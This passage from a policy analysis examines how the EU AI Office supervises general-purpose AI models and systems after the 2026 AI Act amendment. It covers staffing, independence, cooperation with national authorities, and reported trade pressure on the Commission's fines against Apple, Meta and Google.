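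An alert could still put political pressure on the Commission if the public knew about it, because it would be awkward to ignore a warning from a majority of 60 respected scientists. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". It does not say clearly whether an alert counts as an opinion, and the last exception is broad. Requiring the Commission to publish a summary of every alert, and its reasons for acting or not, would make inaction easier to detect without a new agency.

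### Staff and pay

A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The safety team supervises the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety team at 36 people, and the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, puts it at 37. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament in a reply that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

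Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She concluded that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The August requests support her conclusion, because if the 34 people in the regulation and compliance team handle the questions about training data, each has about one company to deal with, on top of guidance, complaints and the new rules on AI systems.

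The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) presented them as an expansion already under way.

Finding the right people has been as difficult as paying for them. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, also led the unit while it was preparing the code of practice that most leading providers now follow. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience, who had worked on telecoms policy and research funding but had no direct experience of AI safety. The unit does have people from industry, including Simon Möller, who came from Google and leads its AI safety work.

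Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told Politico that the Office needs competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication to attract people who can supervise the most advanced companies. The 2026 amendment partly addresses the need for secure contracts. Under its non-binding recitals, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

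Moving supervision to an independent agency would not by itself solve the Office's staffing problems. Most EU agencies use the same pay scales as the Commission, so an engineer who turns down the Office because of the salary would probably turn down the agency too. Agencies also hire many people on temporary contracts, which could make job security worse. Lawmakers could separately give the agency its own pay scale, as the European Central Bank has, but governments that dislike high EU salaries would resist it.

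Fees are more promising. If GPAI providers paid for their own supervision, the supervisor could grow with the industry without competing for money in the EU's yearly budget talks. Lawmakers could also let the Commission charge such a fee for its own Office's supervision, as it already does for the largest online platforms under the DSA.

An agency might recruit specialists more easily, since it could advertise its own posts and would have a single mission. But it would start with a small staff. The two teams that matter most for model supervision had 72 people in July, about half the Office, and some of them would probably prefer to stay at the Commission.

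### The Office's formal independence

The official text of Article 64 does not state that the Office exercises its powers independently. In the European Commission's *Article 64*, the first paragraph says that the Commission develops the EU's AI expertise through the Office, the second requires member states to facilitate the Office's tasks, and the third, added by the 2026 amendment, concerns resources. INNOQ's *Article 64*, an unofficial online version from a software consultancy, could give the impression that the Office is already independent, because it states that the Office "shall exercise its powers" over AI matters "in an independent manner".

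The Office therefore still does badly on most of the tests of independence. Its head has no protected term, so the Commission could move them in a reshuffle without giving reasons related to the Office's cases. The yearly budget negotiation also leaves room for political pressure, even if nobody mentions a case, because the Office's managers know who decides on the next 38 posts.

The Office's formal protection against instructions is equally weak, although there is no public evidence that anyone has told it to drop or soften a case against a model provider. The first months show how close the work is to politics. Virkkunen, whose portfolio also includes strengthening Europe's own technology industry, announced the requests, described the questions and explained what might follow. Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups who wanted early and firm enforcement wrote to her and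 to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They evidently thought that politicians would set the pace.

This arrangement has some advantages, since a commissioner answers to Parliament and can defend an unpopular case in public with more authority than an official could. In her statements so far, the current commissioner has pushed for enforcement. But under the same arrangement, a later commissioner could slow a case down, and the Act would not require anyone to record the reason.

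Court review mainly serves companies that receive a fine, and offers less to those who want the Commission to act. In competition law, a complainant whose complaint is rejected can obtain a formal decision and challenge it in court. Article 89 gives companies that build on a GPAI model a right to complain, but no explicit right to a reasoned answer. Lawmakers could add that right whether the supervisor stays within the Commission or becomes independent.

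Independence would therefore help most with decisions about particular cases: whether to open proceedings, whether to accept a company's commitments, how much to fine it and when to announce the fine. It would not give the Office more engineers or settle whether the Act covers internal testing.

The Commission's decision on whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic is the first of this kind. Opening them would show that it is willing to confront large American companies, but a politically motivated Commission might also open them. If it does not, its reasons will matter more than the outcome, and the Act does not require it to publish them.

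## How the 2026 amendment divides AI systems between the AI Office and national authorities

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of both models and some AI systems, chiefly products that companies build on their own models, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise nearly all other systems. An independent supervisor would have to cooperate with the 27 member states. By June 2026, only nine of them had appointed all the authorities the AI Act requires.

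### Article 75 before the amendment

The original Article 75 gave the Office power to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. For these systems, the Office had all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The rule was only two sentences long, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

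Those sentences did not make the Office's power exclusive, so a national authority could have claimed the right to examine ChatGPT too. They also applied only when a single provider developed both the model and the chatbot, so a company that developed them in separate subsidiaries could have argued that the Office was not in charge.

The amendment kept two other parts of Article 75. Article 75(2) concerns general-purpose AI systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer could use to sort job applications. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must work with the Office to evaluate the system. Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the Office for information about a model when the authority cannot finish its own investigation without that information.

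### What the Office now supervises alone

The final text, which the European Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026, puts the Office in sole charge of two groups of systems:

- Systems that run on a GPAI model, if the same provider, or another provider in the same undertaking, developed both. In EU law an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several legally separate companies.
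- Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are themselves one. The Commission designates these services under the DSA once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The Office's exclusive power covers the providers of these systems. It covers deployers (organisations that use a system) only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. If an employer uses ChatGPT to screen applicants, the Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer.

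In four cases national authorities keep control even though one company developed both the model and the system:

1. Systems related to products that the EU already regulates under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.
2. Systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.
3. Systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, but only where Article 74(6) of the Act covers the system.
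4. Systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges to research the law.

The recitals justify the exceptions by citing existing specialised supervision. An authority that approves medical devices knows more about an AI scanner than the AI Office does, and the manufacturer would gain little from being supervised by both.

The third exception seems to contain a drafting error, because it cites Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions. High-risk systems for police and border work fall under Article 74(8), which requires member states to give supervision to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Read literally, the exception protects national control over banks but not over police forces. The error may not matter in practice, since few police forces will ever develop their own general-purpose model.

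None of the four exceptions applies to the second group. The Office supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large platform, no matter who built the model.

### How the institutions reached the deal

In its proposal to the European Parliament and the Council on 19 November 2025, the Commission reported delays in appointing national authorities. One of its remedies was to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the AI Office. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy. The other 38 match the number of posts that now depend on the 2027 budget, so those posts appear to be for work on AI systems and a planned EU-level sandbox, and would do little to relieve the teams that supervise models.

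The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. It therefore never had to explain why its own department, rather than a separate agency, should receive the larger role.

Governments tried to limit the Office and protect the authorities that already supervise particular sectors. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in early 2026, drafted their compromises. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the first draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second draft, which officials were due to discuss on 18 February, only allowed it to. The second draft also let companies decline simple requests for information and gave the Office's inspectors powers like those in competition cases.

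The second draft gave the Office more freedom by replacing its duty to act with an option, although Agence Europe presented the draft as a restriction. Under a duty, a competitor or campaign group with strong evidence could have argued that the Commission was breaking the law by doing nothing. An option leaves the Commission free to ignore a case for political reasons. There was a good practical argument for the change, since a small staff that has to pursue every reasonable suspicion cannot concentrate on the serious ones. Lawmakers could have kept the discretion and required the Office to publish its reasons for not pursuing a case.

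In March, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It wanted a check on an inactive Commission. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Office would supervise AI in very large platforms, but the authority of the country where the platform is based could step in if the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same infringement. The DSA has a similar rule. For most of the large American platforms, that country would have been Ireland, which hosts their European headquarters and has its own reasons to be lenient with them. Parliament also wanted data protection authorities to take part in the EU-level sandbox when it involves personal data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor to keep control of AI in EU institutions.

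Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. Each side got part of what it wanted:

| | Wanted to protect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | A single supervisor for the largest providers | Exclusive power for the Office over both groups |
| Council | National control in regulated sectors, and limits on the Office | The four exceptions, detailed rules on the Office's powers, and an option instead of a duty to open cases |
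| Parliament | A national fallback for large platforms, resources for the Office, and the Data Protection Supervisor's role | The resources and the Supervisor's role, but no fallback |

The negotiators also wrote the Office's powers into the Act, although Parliament had been willing to let the Commission define them later. The final text leaves the Commission to decide only practical matters, such as access to the case file and how limitation periods work.

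The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole amendment, including a ban on "nudification" apps and later deadlines for high-risk systems, so it is weak evidence of members' views on the Office. The Council approved the deal on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Office could start using its new powers.

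### The Office's powers over AI systems

The Office has the general powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and new Articles 75a to 75d regulate how it uses the most intrusive of these powers. It may open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must then notify the company. Before opening an investigation, it can request information on its own initiative or after a complaint.

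The Office can ask a company for information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may refuse a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. A company that receives a formal decision must answer fully and can challenge the decision in court. In both cases the Office sends a copy to the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

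Inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is needed.

The Office's power to search premises, which applies to AI systems but not to models, covers only premises in the EU. Officials could search a company's office in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco. For American providers, the Office's powers to order access to a system, demand explanations and stop the company from deleting data are probably more useful.

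After an investigation, the Office can either accept binding commitments from the company or find a breach and order the company to correct it. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI and 3% for most other breaches. To enforce an order, the Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can reclaim the costs of its work from a company, but only after finding a breach, so this is not a steady source of income.

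The Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines. If it finds no grounds for a breach decision, it must close the case by a decision under the same article, so it seems to have to publish that decision too. The rules for models contain no such requirement. The Office can still avoid publicity by not opening an investigation.

The amendment also weakens one argument against moving supervision out of the Commission, that officials in one department can easily combine their work on the AI Act and the DSA. Under Article 75a, the Office may use the information it collects about systems only for the AI Act, and a recital allows officials to use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The two teams can still exchange views and avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct, but separate bodies could do that too.

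### How the Office and national authorities cooperate

National authorities continue to supervise the systems in the four exceptions, the systems that firms build on someone else's model, and most deployers. They must help the Office with inspections on their territory, and the Office can ask them to investigate on its behalf. The Office must warn a national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system on that country's market. It must also pass on reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based.

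A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts and cite the rules the company may have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months to say that it will act or explain why it will not.

This provision is one of the few that require the Commission to explain why it has not acted, although only to the authority that asked. It covers AI systems but not models, so an authority could use it to complain about ChatGPT but not about GPT-5.

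The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, is the main forum for keeping national authorities consistent with one another. A subgroup of the Board brings market surveillance authorities together, according to *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the international law firm CMS. The Board can advise and make recommendations, but it cannot overrule the Office or a national authority.

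The Commission has the power to settle certain disputes. If a national authority takes a measure against an AI system, the Commission or an authority in another member state can object. The Commission then consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. CMS expects this procedure, in Article 81, to resolve most inconsistencies, but also predicts some years of conflicting interpretations.

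The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for AI in the EU's own institutions and can fine them. If the Commission buys a tool to select its staff, the Supervisor checks the Commission's use of it, not the AI Office or the Belgian authorities. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech he gave as Supervisor to members of Parliament, described a new unit for this work, separate from his data protection staff. The unit has begun mapping high-risk uses, which are concentrated in employment and in security and justice. When he asked the institutions to look for banned practices, they reported none.

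The arrangement shows that an independent EU body can enforce the AI Act, even against the Commission. The precedent is limited because the Supervisor checks public bodies and has no experience investigating a company with billions in revenue and a large legal team.

### One model and three products

Suppose company A sells a general-purpose model and runs its own chatbot on it. Firm B uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Bank C uses it to build a system that assesses whether customers can repay a loan.

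| Product | Who supervises it | How the supervisor learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | AI Office | Binding request to A |
| A's chatbot | AI Office | The same |
| B's hiring tool | Market surveillance authorities of the countries where B sells it | B's documents, then A, then the Office |
| C's credit system | National financial supervisor, unless the country chooses another authority | C's documents, then A, then the Office |

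The bank's system would be under national control even without the financial exception, because C did not develop the model. The exception would matter if C, or another company in its group, had also developed the model. If A bought firm B, the hiring tool would move from the national authorities to the Office, because both companies would then belong to the same undertaking.

Model providers must document certain information and supply it to the competent authorities and to firms that build on their models (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026). The authority examining the hiring tool can therefore start with what B received from A, and can ask A for the technical documentation. But only the Commission can fine A for refusing. If the authority has made every appropriate effort and still cannot finish its investigation, it can send the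 Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, but the authority has no right to the whole file.

If the hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the national authority may conclude that the bias comes from A's model. The Office may think that B caused it by adapting the model badly, or that A met all its duties, since the Act does not require every model to rank applicants fairly. The authority can order B to correct the tool or take it off the market, but it cannot order A to change the model, so B could face sanctions for a fault it cannot fix.

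The Article 81 procedure could make this worse. If another country objected to the measure against B, the Commission would decide whether the measure was justified while also supervising A. It might be reluctant to accept a finding that implies its own Office overlooked a defective model.

The chatbot could cause a different dispute if an employer puts job applications into it. The national authority may regard the chatbot as a high-risk system, while the Office may accept A's position that the chatbot was never intended for that use. Article 75(2) requires the two to cooperate on the evaluation but does not settle whose view prevails if they disagree. This dispute would not arise soon, because the duties for high-risk systems in employment apply only from 2 December 2027.

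### How ready the national authorities are

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the preparations, found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries apply the Act, published a newer count on 17 June 2026:

- Nine countries had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
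- Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. This group included Germany, France, Spain and Poland.
- Six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Some of these countries may have caught up since, but even countries counted as ready have gaps. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from 6 August, states that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, although a 2025 Danish law names three market surveillance authorities. The law may therefore not cover the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes that had just taken effect.

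The delays make it harder for national authorities to cooperate with the Office. An authority has to send its request for action through its country's single point of contact, so a country without one cannot easily use the only procedure that obliges the Office to explain itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those eight as awaiting a final national decision. The list was probably out of date, since it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta.

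Countries also differ in how many bodies they use. Cyprus gave the whole job to one commissioner, Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. CMS counts about 2,000 authorities across the EU because it includes every body that checks a category of regulated products, even the Greek recycling agency. Most of these will rarely deal with an AI system, so the figure exaggerates how divided supervision is. The seven bodies CMS counts for Bulgaria are authorities that protect fundamental rights. In June, Bulgaria had no market surveillance authority for AI.

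Splitting supervision makes sense because a bank supervisor understands credit scoring and a medicines agency understands diagnostic software. But a firm that sells the same hiring tool in ten countries may get ten different opinions on it.

The Act requires national authorities to act independently but does not require this of the AI Office. However, Hungary has made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, and Ireland's contact point was also a minister, pending the creation of a national AI office. These ministers have political interests too, so giving national authorities more cases would not reliably remove political influence from those cases.

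### What an independent body would change

An independent body could take over only the supervision of models, but the amendment has made that less attractive. The Office now supervises a company's model and its chatbot together, so transferring only the model would split them between two EU supervisors. Moving both would be simpler. AI inside very large platforms is a harder case, because the amendment makes the DSA's risk assessments the starting point for examining it, and the Commission enforces the DSA. If the Commission kept supervising these systems, a platform that builds its own model into its service would still answer to two bodies.

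Lawmakers could also improve referrals. A national authority can ask the Office to act and get an answer within four months. Help Net Security reports that the Office can forward a complaint to a national authority, but the amendment sets no deadline for the authority to respond. A founding law could set the same deadline for both and extend the procedure to models, so that an authority that traces a hiring tool's bias to the underlying model could demand a reasoned reply. It could also revive Parliament's fallback, which would let a national authority act against a large platform if the EU body does not.

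Lawmakers could make these changes without creating a new body. The changes would make inaction more visible whether or not the Office stays in the Commission.

A transfer of supervision would make the biggest difference in disputes. If lawmakers moved supervision but left Article 81 unchanged, the Commission would still make the final decision on national measures against AI systems, including cases like B's that depend on a model it no longer supervised. Giving that power to the new body would make it a judge of its own work on models. A panel of national authorities with no stake in the case would be fairer, and would work much as the European Data Protection Board does when it settles disputes between data protection authorities. The Meroni doctrine would require the law to set precise criteria for either body's decisions.

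Giving national authorities seats on the new body's board would add expertise and make governments more willing to accept the body. It would also expose the board to any political pressure those authorities face at home. With Hungary's current choice of authority, for example, a minister's representative could vote on a case against a company that is investing in Hungary. The authorities could instead vote on guidelines and general policy, while a small group of full-time members decides individual cases. Parliament's 2023 plan did not include this division.

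National staff could also join the body's teams. The amendment already lets the Office appoint experts, investigators and auditors from national authorities, with those authorities' consent, to help it supervise AI systems. A founding law could make this mandatory, as the anti-money-laundering rules on joint supervisory teams do. In a case about hiring software, officials who know national labour law could help engineers who know the model. In June 2026, however, six countries had not yet appointed an authority that could send staff.

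## Trade pressure and the Commission's decisions on Apple, Meta and Google

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the Commission fined Apple, Meta and Google while negotiating tariffs with the United States. Before each fine, journalists citing unnamed sources reported that the Commission had delayed it to avoid provoking President Donald Trump. These reports are the main evidence for the argument about political influence, because the commissioners who decided these fines would probably also decide fines under the AI Act. Since the Commission eventually imposed all the fines, the reports are evidence of delays, and perhaps of smaller fines, but not of dropped cases.

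### Apple and Meta

The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta under the DMA in March 2024. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying to avoid it.

Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, had aimed to decide both cases by March 2025. On 8 April she told MEPs that the Commission would miss that deadline, according to Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements*. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission had planned to announce its decisions on 15 April and had told at least one of the companies, but had postponed the announcement shortly before the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, met American officials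 in Washington on 14 April. A spokesperson replied that the technical work was complete but that the Commission had not announced any date.

On 23 April the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (Pingen 2025, *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DMA*). The next day the White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion".

If the Wall Street Journal was right, the trade talks delayed the decisions by about eight days. The delay did little harm, but it would mean that the date of a legal decision depended on the trade commissioner's travel plans. The talks may also have affected the size of the fines. AppleInsider cited earlier reports that the Commission planned to cut them drastically for fear of retaliation. Both fines were far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, but they were also the first under a new law, and a regulator has good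 reasons to start low when companies could not be sure what the rules required.

### Google's advertising business

Since 2023 the Commission had suspected Google of favouring its own advertising services over competitors' services. It pursued this case under competition law, not the DMA, but the commissioners decide on fines the same way under both.

In early September 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission had suspended a fine a few hours before its planned announcement because Šefčovič objected. MLex also reported that Gail Slater, who led the antitrust division of the US Justice Department, had emailed the Commission to suggest a postponement. The Commission denied both claims, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. It said that the investigation was continuing, it had taken no decision, and its cooperation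 with American authorities did not influence its internal procedures.

The Commission's spokesperson added that the commissioners decide such cases together and that "All members have their say". This confirms on the record that a trade commissioner may object to a competition fine, so Šefčovič broke no rule if he did object. The remark is therefore better evidence than anything from MLex's unnamed sources.

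One named politician, Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, supported the reports. He said that the cabinet (personal staff) of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had blocked the fine since May, according to Briefly's *MEPs blast Commission over claims it blocked Google adtech fine*. Schwab belongs to von der Leyen's party, so he had little partisan reason to accuse her, but he did not work in the cabinet and may have repeated what others told him.

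The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion later that month, and Trump threatened new tariffs.

### Google Search and Google Play

In March 2025 the Commission told Google that it seemed to be breaking the DMA by displaying its own services, such as hotel bookings, more prominently than those of rivals in Google Search, and by restricting app developers on Google Play from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

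The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 21 April 2026 that the Commission had finished its Google case but delayed the fine. According to reports covered in Heise's *Halt of Google fine?*, the Commission had planned to announce a fine of more than a billion euros in March, but von der Leyen personally stopped it indefinitely. PPC Land reported that in late May the Austrian newspaper Der Standard also cited sources who said she had wanted to avoid antagonising Trump.

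The Commission gave a different explanation, saying in May that it had allowed Google a little more time because the company's previous proposal had fallen short (CGTN, 2026). A spokesperson told Reuters (2026) that the Commission was more interested in finding solutions with Google than in "simply issuing a fine". Both accounts could be true, since a company that offers concessions can reasonably ask for time, and a Commission worried about tariffs would be more willing to grant it.

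In an open letter, 34 civil society organisations expressed "grave concern" about the reports, though they acknowledged in the version published by Check My Ads (2026) that nobody had confirmed them. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) nevertheless states as fact that von der Leyen "personally directed" the delay. The evidence does not justify that certainty, because it still consists of newspaper reports from unnamed sources.

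On 23 July the Commission fined Google €460 million for its conduct in search and €430 million for its app store rules, and gave it 60 days to comply. An EU official put the total at 0.22% of Google's turnover, according to Daily Sabah's *New row with US in sight as EU slaps Google*, which implies a legal maximum of about €40 billion. The fine was also smaller than the April reports had described. Handelsblatt's sources said in May that Google had compromised with the Commission on several points, according to Heise's *Digital Markets Act*.

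A senior EU official denied that the date of the Google fine had anything to do with tariffs, according to *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026), but the order of events leaves room for suspicion. The EU agreed a trade deal with Trump in July 2025, accepting a 15% tariff on most of its exports, but ratified it only in June 2026, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. The fine followed a month later. The Commission may have waited for ratification, or Google may have needed until then to improve its offer.

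| Case | Announcement first planned, according to unnamed sources | Fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta | 15 April 2025 | 23 April 2025 | €500 million and €200 million |
| Google advertising | 2 September 2025 | September 2025 | €2.95 billion |
| Google Search and Google Play | March 2026 | 23 July 2026 | €890 million |

A four-month delay matters more than an eight-day one, because Google's competitors lose customers in the meantime. But the Commission had spent more than two years on the case, so the reported intervention would account for only a small part of that time.

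### Washington's response

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, warned that the July fines threatened the stability of transatlantic trade. The fines came a day before the White House was due to impose a new round of tariffs, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). On 24 July Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the government to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. Tariffs would follow unless the EU reversed its penalties, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026).

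Trump does not seem to have carried out this threat quickly. On 28 November, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a campaigner's article on the conservative website Townhall, still urged him to formally open the investigation.

The US has also used other forms of pressure. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026) reports that the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country in December 2025. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who signed the decision that created the AI Office. The others worked for non-governmental organisations that study or oppose disinformation and online hate. The administration had also threatened European companies, including Siemens, SAP and Mistral.

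Officials have partly admitted that such threats affect them. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, a Romanian summary, quotes an unnamed EU official who said they were "not stupid" and avoided needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure kept it from opening investigations. His denial does not cover the timing or size of fines, the subject of most of the reports.

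Bruegel describes a longer history of the Commission yielding to pressure. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy after US threats, and in 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. These examples show that threats can work, but in both cases the Commission was preparing new rules, which would not have involved an independent enforcer.

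### The opposite error

A supervisor can also be too harsh. Bruegel fears that the Commission might punish foreign companies to reduce Europe's dependence on their technology. The AI Act would let the Commission do this because the concept of systemic risk is still vague in practice.

The evidence for this fear is weak. Bruegel counted how often the words "protect European" appeared in the Commission's digital policy documents, and found an average of four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. But this count would include promises to protect European consumers or children as well as European companies.

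American critics point out that only American companies have been fined under the DMA so far. They also quote Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, who according to Townhall called a large Google fine "a new revenue stream" that could reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. Lower contributions are a temptation for governments, although Haddad does not decide cases. An independent agency would not remove that temptation, because its fines would normally go into the same budget.

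Court rulings are a better test of whether the Commission has been unfair. In July 2026 the EU's top court upheld its fine of about €4.1 billion against Google over the Android operating system. The EU's General Court had earlier annulled another Google fine, of €1.49 billion, and the Commission appealed. In the advertising case, an American judge separately found that Google had illegally monopolised the market. These rulings suggest that the Commission sometimes gets a case wrong, but not that it habitually invents cases against American firms. Judges can correct an excessive fine, even if it takes years, so an independent supervisor is needed more where the danger is too little enforcement.

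Public criticism could also push the Commission to be harsher. After the reports about von der Leyen, the European Parliament passed a resolution demanding that the Commission finish its DMA cases at once, without political considerations, and impose proportionate fines. The MEPs wanted to protect enforcement from politics, but they also put political pressure on pending cases, so an independent body would need protection from Parliament too.

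### Pressure on behalf of European companies

European governments have their own technology firms to defend. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, instead of binding rules on foundation models, but the final Act kept binding duties. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

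Companies tried again in 2025, when about 50 European firms, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the duties for GPAI providers took effect that August, according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). Virkkunen indicated that she was open to delays. More than 40 experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, urged the Commission to hold firm, as did 52 civil society organisations. The GPAI duties took effect on time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, and lawmakers later postponed them.

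These were disputes about what the law should require, and governments and companies can legitimately lobby over that. Independence matters when similar pressure reaches an individual case. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has a reason to spare national champions, since it needs their governments' votes for legislation and the EU budget. If the AI Office found that Mistral had not properly assessed the risks of a new model, for example, the commissioners might have to decide on its fine while seeking French support for the next seven-year budget.

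There is no public evidence that the Commission has spared a European model provider. The possibility still matters because the pressure would be less visible than Trump's. A government can ask in private for a favour for one company, and the Commission has little reason to reveal the request. An agency would not bargain with France over the budget or new laws, but a French official on its board might still try to protect Mistral.

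### Bruegel's game

Bruegel uses a simple game between the EU and the US to show why independence could help against foreign threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its digital rules against American companies, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit *B* and the US a loss *L*. Tariffs start a trade war, in which the EU loses *D*(EU) and the US loses *D*(US). Bruegel assumes that *B* is greater than *L*, so enforcement creates value overall, and that *D*(EU) is greater than *B*, so the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcing.

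Suppose *B* is 3, *L* is 2, *D*(EU) is 5 and *D*(US) is 4. In each cell of the table, the EU's result comes first and the US's second.

| | US imposes tariffs | US imposes no tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | −2, −6 | 3, −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | −5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing whether the US imposes tariffs (−2 rather than −5) or not (3 rather than 0). The US does better without tariffs whether the EU enforces (−2 rather than −6) or not (0 rather than −4). The EU therefore enforces, the US imposes no tariffs, and the payoffs are 3 for the EU and −2 for the US.

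Now suppose the US convinces the EU that it will impose tariffs if, and only if, the EU enforces. The EU can no longer get 3. It gets −2 if it enforces and suffers the tariffs, and 0 if it gives up. A Commission that weighs trade against enforcement would give up, so the US would get 0 instead of −2 and never have to impose the tariffs.

If an independent agency enforces the law whatever the trade consequences, the bottom row of the table disappears, because nobody in the EU can order the agency to stop. The US then loses 2 if it accepts enforcement and 6 if it imposes tariffs. Tariffs would not change the agency's decision, so the US has no reason to carry out its threat.

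The EU also has no reason to yield unless it thinks the US is likely enough to carry out its threat. If it puts that probability at *p*, its expected payoff from enforcing is 3 − 5*p*, which is better than the 0 it gets from yielding as long as *p* is below 60%. The Commission did fine Apple, Meta and Google, so it may have doubted that Trump would follow through or valued enforcement more than the game assumes.

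The game also leaves out what the Commission allegedly did, which was to wait and then fine. Waiting avoids the tariffs while a trade deal is still fragile and secures most of the benefit later. This is tempting for a body responsible for both trade and enforcement, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness.

### Where the game could fail

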